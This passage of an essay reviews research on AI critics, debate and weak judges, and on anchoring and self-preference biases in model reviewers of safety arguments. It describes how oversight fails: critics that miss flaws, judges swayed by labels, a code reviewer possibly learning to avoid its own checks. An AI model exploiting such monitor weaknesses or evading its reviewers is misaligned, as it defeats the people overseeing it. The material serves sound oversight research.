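*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative recent trial with people. Participants recruited online judged whether sentences from the AI model Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker had researched each sentence, and the team varied how much of the fact-checker's work participants saw. The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure and right only about 60% of the time. Unaided participants were right 69.3% of the time.

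People who saw only the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations, not its verdict, were 73.3% accurate. When the verdict was correct, their accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for unaided people, a difference that could be due to chance. If agreeing with the verdict counts as accepting it, d′, which measures how well people distinguish correct verdicts from wrong ones, is roughly 0.85 for unaided people and 1.18 for those who saw the search results and quotations.

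People who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict did even better when the model was right, at 84% to 86%, but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Overall, they did not improve significantly. This pattern would be expected if the model's reasoning and verdict acted as a second anchor.

Of nine kinds of help, only the quotations produced a significant gain (*p* = 0.023), so luck may have contributed. In a later round, after the pool of raters had more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and quotations no longer helped. The version with reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score made people less accurate than they were alone. A critique may help an experienced safety reviewer less than it helped these beginners, and could reduce the reviewer's accuracy more.

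Human critics can also have too much influence. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) argues that an early judgment of a scientific paper may anchor later ones, and that adding reviewers doesn't stop a single unchecked review from swaying the decision.

Wang and colleagues propose that whoever writes a critique should not also turn it into a recommendation to accept or reject. In a safety review, the critic could send the reviewer only its specific claims, each with a reference to the log that supports it. A colleague could hold back the critic's overall verdict until the reviewer has recorded her own. The reviewer should also write down her doubts before she opens the critique, since the labellers and contractors seem to have added less once they had a list.

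### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested critiques on AI judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). One model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The proposer and critic could both win if the solution was correct and the critic endorsed it. The researchers compared this setup, which they call proposer-critic debate, with open consultancy, in which the judge heard only from the proposer.

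The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from examples. The team scored judges by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for right solutions and one for wrong solutions. Each F1 score combines the share of the judge's "right" or "wrong" labels that are correct with the share of right or wrong solutions that the judge identifies, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

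| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
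| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

The last column covers a sample of the judges' correct verdicts. The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt, and this is probably the safer estimate.

Where the critic helped, it mainly made judges less likely to accept wrong solutions. In the first pairing, the published error rates imply that the judge accepted about 95% of right solutions with or without a critic, but accepted only about 33% of wrong ones with a critic, compared with 61% without. That raises d′ from roughly 1.4 to 2.1.

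Elasky's team identify two conditions for such a gain. The critic must be better at classifying solutions than the judge is when shown only the solution. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critic had no real advantage. The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony.

In one programming task, a program had to build a tree with a given number of points and a given total size for its branches. Without a critic, the judge ran the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. When a critic objected that the program accepted totals that no tree could have, the judge made up its own case with three points, worked out that the smallest possible total was 5, and saw that the program would accept a total of 3.

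The gpt-oss judge did the opposite on another task. The critic correctly warned that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge made a neat table of checks, wrongly stated that the program had a special rule for zero, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

Five pairings are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially since both conditions failed in the same two. Claude Opus also labeled which judges had done their own checking, and no person has verified those labels. But a further test supports the first condition. When the team replaced the judge in the first pairing with one as large as the critic, the gain shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge needed less help.

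In the three successful pairings, the judges scored within 3 points of the critics, so they would have done about as well by copying the critic. Checking the critic matters more when it may be worse than the company thinks. Before relying on a critic, the company could give it and the reviewers the same safety arguments with known flaws, to see whether the critic does better than the reviewers and whether the reviewers open the logs it cites.

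Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full exchange in 94% to 99% of cases. These judges could already see the whole problem and solution, so later speeches could add few new facts. In a safety review, a developer's reply might add one, such as that the agent had stopped making progress long before the time limit. Safety reviews could sensibly use a single critique and allow a reply only if it adds something the reviewer can check. But even the basic gain was measured with AI judges on tasks with definite answers, and "safe enough to deploy" is a much vaguer claim to verify.

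### What silence from a critic is worth

The critics missed flaws more often than they invented them. On the puzzles, they rejected correct solutions in fewer than 2% of cases, compared with 3% to 11% on the programming tasks. The team suggests that a false explanation of what a program does is easier to make plausible.

Based on the published rates, when Opus 4.6 objected to a solution, the solution was wrong about 92% of the time, so its objections were strong evidence of an error. Its agreement was only mildly reassuring, because about 26% of the solutions it agreed with were still wrong, compared with 39% to 40% of all solutions. Trębacz and colleagues likewise warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

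In 85% to 100% of the missed flaws that the team reviewed, the critic had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem. It checked whether the proposer had applied its rule correctly, but not whether the rule was right. Judges who endorsed wrong puzzle solutions nearly always made the same mistake. A critic of the deployment document could make it too, by confirming that the agent failed every test and that all 3,000 sessions ended without harm, but never asking whether either fact supports the conclusion.

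### Models that settle their own disagreement

A weak judge may not be able to follow two strong models at all. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, therefore ask the models to narrow the dispute themselves:

1. Two models answer a question independently and disagree.
2. Each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, meaning the premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
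3. Each reconsiders its confidence, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. They repeat this until they agree or have taken five turns.
5. The judge reads the exchange and chooses an answer.

For the coding agent, the crux might be whether it failed the tests because it ran out of time. A reviewer who couldn't assess the whole argument could still check that.

With this method, weak AI judges answered 62.1% of 620 expert-level questions correctly, averaged over all conditions. They scored 49.2% after a debate with fixed positions, 57.0% after reading two separate arguments, and about 20% alone. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

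These results barely test whether weak judges can check a crux, because the judges hardly ever had to. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases on every dataset. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. It was right about 63% of the time, so roughly a third of the disputes must have ended with both models agreeing on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. Anyone who knew which model in each pair was stronger would have averaged 64.6% accuracy by always taking that model's first answer.

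The method also assumes that both models are honest. In a safety review, the models' original disagreement may be their most useful output, and a later consensus could hide it. The reviewer should see both first answers and the crux of the disagreement, and should check the crux even if the models have since agreed.

### Two critiques of the coding agent

A good critique of the deployment document might read:

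> The failed tests do not show that the agent lacks these capabilities. The settings file allows 30 minutes per test and does not let the agent run its own code, while the deployment plan allows four hours and lets the agent run its code. In 9 of the 12 tests, the log ends at the time limit. If the agent also fails under the planned conditions, this objection no longer applies.

The reviewer can compare the settings file with the deployment plan in a few minutes. Then she reads the ends of the 12 logs. If the critic is right about those, she asks the developer to repeat the tests with four hours and the missing permission. She never has to trust the critic, and she can see from the critique what result would answer it.

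A bad critique might read:

> No set of tests can cover every situation, so the evidence is limited. In session 1,842 the agent deleted a production backup, which contradicts the claim of 3,000 sessions without harm. A yearly risk of 2% would be more realistic than 0.5%.

The critique's first sentence applies to every safety argument, so the reviewer can set it aside. She checks the log of the session named in the second sentence and finds that the agent was following an engineer's instructions when it deleted a temporary copy it had made itself, so that sentence is weaker than the reference to a session makes it look. The third gives no source for its 2% figure, and adopting it would only replace one anchor with another.

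Skipping the check would be a mistake even though the document should fail. If she returned it because of the deleted backup, the developer could refute her in a single message. She might then feel that the argument had held up under a serious challenge, and approve it with both real flaws still in it.

The good critique has a gap too, since it omits the fact that the trial sessions were easy. The reviewer still needs her own list of doubts to work through after dealing with the critic's.

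### Critics that share the author's errors

A model can find some of its own mistakes. In the experiments by Elasky's team, the critic was the same model as the proposer and rejected between 47% and 78% of the proposer's wrong solutions, depending on the pairing. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and a fresh attempt can take a different route. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a study of models as reviewers, found that only 52.2% of findings overlapped within the same model, so a repeat review by one model can turn up something new.

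A critic may also detect a flaw without describing it. Saunders and colleagues trained one model to write summaries, judge whether they were flawed and criticise them. Its critiques lagged behind its judgments, and the gap did not clearly narrow as models grew larger, which suggests that it could detect flaws it didn't describe. A company could therefore ask a critic for the probability that the argument is unsound as well as for its reasons. A high probability with only weak reasons would be grounds to keep looking for flaws.

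Repeated reviews don't help with a flaw the model never notices. OpenAI's code reviewer and code writer are the same underlying model. When the reviewer had less time to think, its ability to find known bugs dropped faster on model-written code than on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both in practice, but say they have no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks.

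Using a critic from another developer helps, but less than one might hope. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims, and measured a correlation of about 0.25 between their errors. Suppose that two critics each miss 30% of flaws. If their errors were independent, both would miss 9%. With a correlation of 0.25, both would miss

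0.3² + 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 14%.

The same study found that choosing models from different families lowered the correlation but did not remove the blind spot.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an analysis of AI code review, explains why variety among critics isn't enough: a different model can catch errors in what the author wrote, but it has no basis for noticing an unwritten requirement without an outside statement of what the code should do. Two critics from different companies could both accept that "harm" means harm within a session, because the deployment document defines it that way. A written requirement that the agent's changes must still work six months later would give either critic something to check the document against.

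A company can also measure how much a second critic adds. Suppose it plants 40 omissions in old safety arguments and each critic misses 12. If the misses were independent, both critics would miss about 4 of the same omissions. If they miss 9 of the same ones, the second critic has caught only 3 of the 12 that the first missed, and the company would probably do better to spend the money on a person who has run the tests.

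## AI reviewers and debiasing prompts

A company could give the deployment document to a language model and tell it to consider the opposite, or to run a premortem, before giving a verdict. Psychologists designed these procedures for people, so they may not work on models. But AI judges need some help, since some have abandoned correct answers after reading a debate and others have summarised a critic's claims without checking them.

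Models don't share every human weakness. The intelligence analysts who used the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses mostly didn't consider how common each tribe was. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave six models problems that required the same kind of information, and their direct answers were nearly perfect. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) found that describing a choice in terms of gains or losses moved seven models in the opposite direction from people. A remedy that corrects the human bias could make such a model's bias worse.

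### How to measure anchoring in a model

Of the six biases Kraishan tested, only anchoring ran in the human direction in every model. Researchers usually measure it by changing the anchor and seeing how far the answer moves. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, asked 11 models 60 questions, such as how much water the world's avocado growers use in a year. The model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than an anchor, then gave its own estimate. The team ran each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, and calculated

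anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

For the avocados, the anchors were 10.85 and 3.65 billion cubic metres. If a model's median estimates were 8.6 and 5, its index would be 3.6 / 7.2 = 0.5, meaning that the gap between the estimates was half the gap between the anchors. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6.

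Another 40 questions came with an irrelevant number, such as the number of socks in a drawer. For these, the team measured how much the answer changed in either direction, which captures distraction as well as a pull toward the number. Across both kinds of question, 22% to 61% of questions met the team's threshold for anchoring, depending on the model.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so researchers can also calculate its average answer from those probabilities instead of asking the same question repeatedly. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, did this with six small, old models, on questions such as what percentage of United Nations members are Asian countries. Raising an arbitrary anchor from 10 to 65 usually raised the average answer, with a median shift of about 7 percentage points across the models.

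The probabilities a model assigns to its possible verdicts can reveal an influence that a single verdict doesn't show. If the 0.5% figure raises a model's chance of approving the coding agent from 60% to 90%, a company that asks once will probably see an approval either way. But the method requires access to the probabilities, which not every developer provides.

Neither method shows why the answer moved. Huang and colleagues think that selective accessibility, in which an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, is a partial analogy for anchoring in models. They traced the influence of individual words inside one small model, on only ten questions, and found that the anchor mattered mainly in the early layers. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) links anchoring to pathways between a model's components, and these pathways vary with the model family and its training.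 Valencia-Clavijo cautions that human-like behaviour doesn't imply a human-like mechanism. An anchor could therefore shift a model's answer without making it recall any particular facts. If so, listing contrary facts might not undo the shift.

### Does more reasoning help?

Huang and colleagues tried six remedies for anchoring on two small models. None eliminated it, and some made it worse. Giving Llama-3.1-8B helpful background facts raised its share of anchored questions from 35% to 51%. They concluded that reasoning helped most, but a year later Kraishan found that more reasoning made no reliable difference.

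| | Huang and colleagues | Kraishan |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring questions | 100, mostly estimates of facts | 5 managerial decisions |
| Models | 11, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 | 7, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 |
| Runs per question in each condition | Usually 100 | 10 |
| Test of reasoning | Different models, plus a reasoning prompt on two small ones | The same model or a close relative, with more or less reasoning |
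| Result | 22–25% of questions anchored in reasoning models, 27–61% in others | No reliable decline in anchoring |

Kraishan's design isolates the effect of reasoning better than Huang's, because the models Huang compared differ in many other ways. The gap in Huang's results is also small. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, was anchored on 25% of questions, and GPT-4o, which doesn't, on 27%. But Kraishan's five questions are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from reasoning. Kraishan's models also didn't reason for long. Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 620 tokens (short pieces of text) on average even when it could use 8,192, so the study is weak evidence about a reviewer that reasons for an hour.

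The tasks may explain part of the disagreement. A model can estimate the avocados' water use from the size of the harvest and typical irrigation, without starting from the anchor. A managerial decision offers no such calculation. Reviewing the coding agent involves both kinds of problem. Reasoning should help a model calculate what 3,000 clean sessions can show, but the model has less to calculate when estimating the yearly risk itself.

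The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. Huang and colleagues got their best result with a prompt that told the model to set its own criteria before accepting any reference value. The share of questions on which Llama was anchored fell from 35% to 25%, though the share for the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, stayed at about 40%. Both models improved on the questions with a relevant anchor, which are closer to a safety review. Llama's share fell from 38% to 19% and Qwen's from 43% to 35%.

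Kraishan tried a simpler instruction, to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Without it, the anchor moved answers by an average of 16% of the scale, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. Restating the numbers reduced this shift by about 0.15 of a step. Anchoring fell on all five questions, but the result just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). A reduction this small would barely matter in a review.

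Newer models may resist arbitrary anchors better. In Jhang's November 2026 study, numbers described as randomly generated barely changed the estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, the questions had known answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol knew so many of them that Jhang dropped the anchoring tests planned for that model. A model reviewing a new coding agent has no remembered incident rate to rely on instead of the 0.5%.

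### Human remedies as prompts

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing "consider the opposite" on models. It used a puzzle in which the player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, proposes other sets of three, learns whether each fits, and guesses the rule. People tend to propose numbers that fit their current guess, and the models did too. One prompt, Think-in-Opposites, told the model to make its next set the opposite of the last in some respect. Another, Dual-Goal, asked for two rules, one for the sets that fit and one for those that don't.

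Six of the models reasoned before answering. They found the rule 42% of the time with the ordinary prompt and an average of 56% of the time with the two new prompts, Think-in-Opposites and Dual-Goal. The published rates for the five models that didn't reason average 19% with the ordinary prompt, 25% with Think-in-Opposites and 13% with Dual-Goal.

This is encouraging for a reviewer that can request evidence, because choosing which numbers to try is like choosing which log to open. It is weaker evidence of how a model would judge a finished argument. The puzzle also gave truthful feedback after each of up to 45 attempts, and a reviewer reading a developer's document doesn't get such feedback.

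The habit transferred to another task. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on its own Think-in-Opposites answers, then gave it competition mathematics problems and told it whenever it was wrong. Within five retries it solved 60% of the problems on one test, compared with 33% for the original model, but a larger model gained little.

Researchers have used premortem prompts mainly to improve a model's own work. In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models list possible harms and their consequences before responding, which made the responses safer. *SIMMER* (2026) reports that a similar prompt cut the failures in GPT-5.4's plans by about 1.5 per task. A model that plans more carefully won't necessarily be better at spotting flaws in someone else's safety argument.

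No published study appears to have tested a premortem or devil's advocate prompt on models that judge arguments. Either prompt could simply make a model reject more arguments. For forecasting questions, Reber and colleagues wrote a premortem prompt that had a model imagine that the consensus forecast was badly wrong because it was too high, and then because it was too low. To reduce the risk of excessive rejection, an AI reviewer could similarly imagine that the company wrongly approved the coding agent, and then that the company wrongly rejected it.

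Another human technique is to average several estimates. Jhang asked models for five weighted estimates instead of one. On questions with random anchors, the average anchoring index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B, a small model, but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b. The request also made gpt-oss-120b worse at accepting information about what had already happened, but made Sonnet 5.5 slightly better at it. A company should therefore test a prompt on the model that will do the reviewing, because a prompt that worked on another model may not work on that one.

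### When the judge agrees with the conclusion

An AI judge may rate an argument highly because the judge agrees with the conclusion. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models rate how persuasive arguments were, from 1 to 7. In one example, the bare sentence "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" scored 6, while the same sentence with "can" instead of "cannot" scored 1. Human raters gave both sentences 1 because neither contains an argument.

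Four versions of the prompt, including one that told the model to judge the rhetoric regardless of whether it agreed, failed to remove the bias on harmful and false claims. In 88% of the cases the team analysed, the model noted that the sentence lacked evidence but still gave it a high score. A company therefore can't assume that a model based its verdict on its written critique, even when the critique is sensible.

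To test whether true statements are simply more persuasive, Zahraei and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about a thousand documents praising Soriel Anvik, a person they had invented. The model's rating of "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose from 1 to 6. The average change was much smaller, at a little over one point, but truth can't explain these changes because there are no facts about Anvik. A model that has read a great deal about how carefully its developer tests for safety might similarly favour an argument that the developer's agent is safe, though nobody has tested that.

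METR avoided this problem by rating Anthropic's claims separately from the arguments for them. When the reviewer is a model, a company can add a quick check by deleting the evidence from the document, leaving the conclusions, and asking a new copy of the model to rate how well the document supports them. If the score barely falls, the model was probably rating the conclusions rather than the support for them.

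AI judges may also favour text that they or related models wrote. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced the term self-enhancement bias for a judge's preference for its own answers, and *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) broadens it to the judge's own family of models. The 2023 work used models that are now very old. More recently, Mythos 5.1 was slightly lenient toward transcripts labelled as Claude's, which shows a small effect of the name alone. Hiding the name should remove that effect, but the judge might still recognise a familiar style, or find an argument convincing because it would have made the same mistake.

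### Labels and earlier verdicts

Models that check code for security flaws are a closer parallel to safety review. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code with different accompanying information. In one experiment, they told the models that an automated analysis had marked the code either "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". With the "VULNERABLE" label, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the flawed samples, but also 32 points more of the harmless ones. GPT 5.2 did the opposite, flagging 9 points fewer of the flawed samples and 11 points fewer of the harmless ones.

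The label mainly changed the models' criterion, not their ability to tell good code from bad. How the team framed the task had a similar effect. Telling models that correctly identifying safe code prevents delays made them miss many more flaws, whereas mentioning the damage a security breach can cause left detection near its normal level. A company that tells an AI reviewer about its release date could lower the reviewer's standards in the same way.

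These effects may be unusually large because the task was so hard. In the experiment on authors' reputations, half of the C and C++ samples were flawed, and 49% to 55% of the samples that models flagged were flawed, so the models did little better than guessing. A judge that can barely tell flawed code from sound code has more reason to rely on a label. Averages can also hide an effect. Attributing code to a security expert instead of a junior developer hardly changed how many flaws Claude found, but it reversed 27 individual verdicts, 12 in one direction and 15 in the other.

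### Forgetting on request

A person can't unsee a label, and telling a model to ignore one doesn't work well either. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked two models to make decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. They measured how much this information changed the log-odds of answering "yes".

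Telling GPT-4.1 a person's race and gender shifted its answers by an average of 3.85 from those it gave without that information, enough to turn an even chance into 98%. Asking it to answer as if it didn't know these details increased the shift to 9.24. Showing it a version with the details removed, in the same conversation, gave a shift of 7.25. These instructions reduced some of the systematic favouring of particular groups, but they didn't recreate the decision the model would have made without the information.

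The blind answer is, by definition, the answer from a new copy of the model that never received the information. The original model usually adopted that answer when it saw it. In a second experiment, about disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 followed the blind copy 83% of the time when the copy sided with the user and 76% of the time when it didn't. A company should therefore record the blind copy's verdict directly, without letting a model that has seen the information decide whether to use it.

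In security reviews, too, removing material seems to work better than warning reviewers about it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes an experiment in which separating code from unverifiable comments protected AI reviewers better than telling them to distrust the comments. In a safety review, one copy of the AI reviewer can judge the test logs before another copy reads the argument.

### Many copies of the coding agent's reviewer

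With a human reviewer, a company gets only one first reading. With a model, it can start each reading with an empty memory and change one thing at a time:

| One copy reads | Another copy reads | A difference suggests that |
|---|---|---|
| The logs and the deployment plan | The same material plus the model's argument | The argument changed the verdict |
| The document with its 0.5% estimate | The same document with 5% | The number is an anchor |
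| The document with its author named | The document without a name | The author's identity matters |
| The test results first | The 3,000 clean sessions first | The order matters |
| That the agent failed every test | That it passed every test | It may judge good and bad news by different standards |

Jhang measures anchoring on a logarithmic scale, which suits risks that vary by factors of ten. Suppose the copies estimate a yearly risk of 1% after reading 0.5%, and 3% after reading 5%. The index is then

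ln(3 / 1) / ln(5 / 0.5) ≈ 0.48.

Almost half of the tenfold difference between the two numbers appears in the estimates. The document gives no basis for either number, so a good reviewer's index should be close to zero.

To answer Lord and colleagues' question, a person has to imagine how she would have judged the tests if the results had been alarming. In the last row of the table, a new copy of the AI reviewer reads a version with alarming results instead. If that copy objects that 30 minutes was too short for a fair test, while the copy that read the reassuring version accepted the same limit, the company has found both a double standard and a defect worth checking. Both copies need to see the test settings for this to work.

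The company should run each version several times, since a single pair of verdicts may differ by chance. It should average the verdicts from both orders, or send the case to a person if changing the order reverses the verdict. These steps show whether irrelevant details are determining the model's verdicts, but they do not make it better at recognising a flaw.

### Nine runs are not nine reviewers

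Repeated runs can look like a panel of reviewers. Suppose that an AI reviewer approves unsound arguments 60% of the time. If nine runs were independent, the chance that all nine would approve an unsound argument would be

0.6⁹ ≈ 1%.

A company might then treat nine approvals as strong evidence of safety. But runs of one model tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose that 60 of every 100 unsound arguments have a flaw the model rarely notices, and it approves them in 95% of runs. The other 40 have a flaw it usually notices, and it approves them in 7.5% of runs. The overall approval rate is still 60%, but the chance of nine approvals is now

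0.6 × 0.95⁹ + 0.4 × 0.075⁹ ≈ 38%.

Clearing the model's memory between runs doesn't remove the blind spot, because it is in the model itself. Jhang points out that five estimates in a single answer are even less independent than estimates from separate runs, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context.

Running several copies of an AI reviewer is more useful for collecting objections than for counting votes. If eight reviews approve the coding agent and a ninth includes a question about how long the tests lasted, the company should still check the logs.
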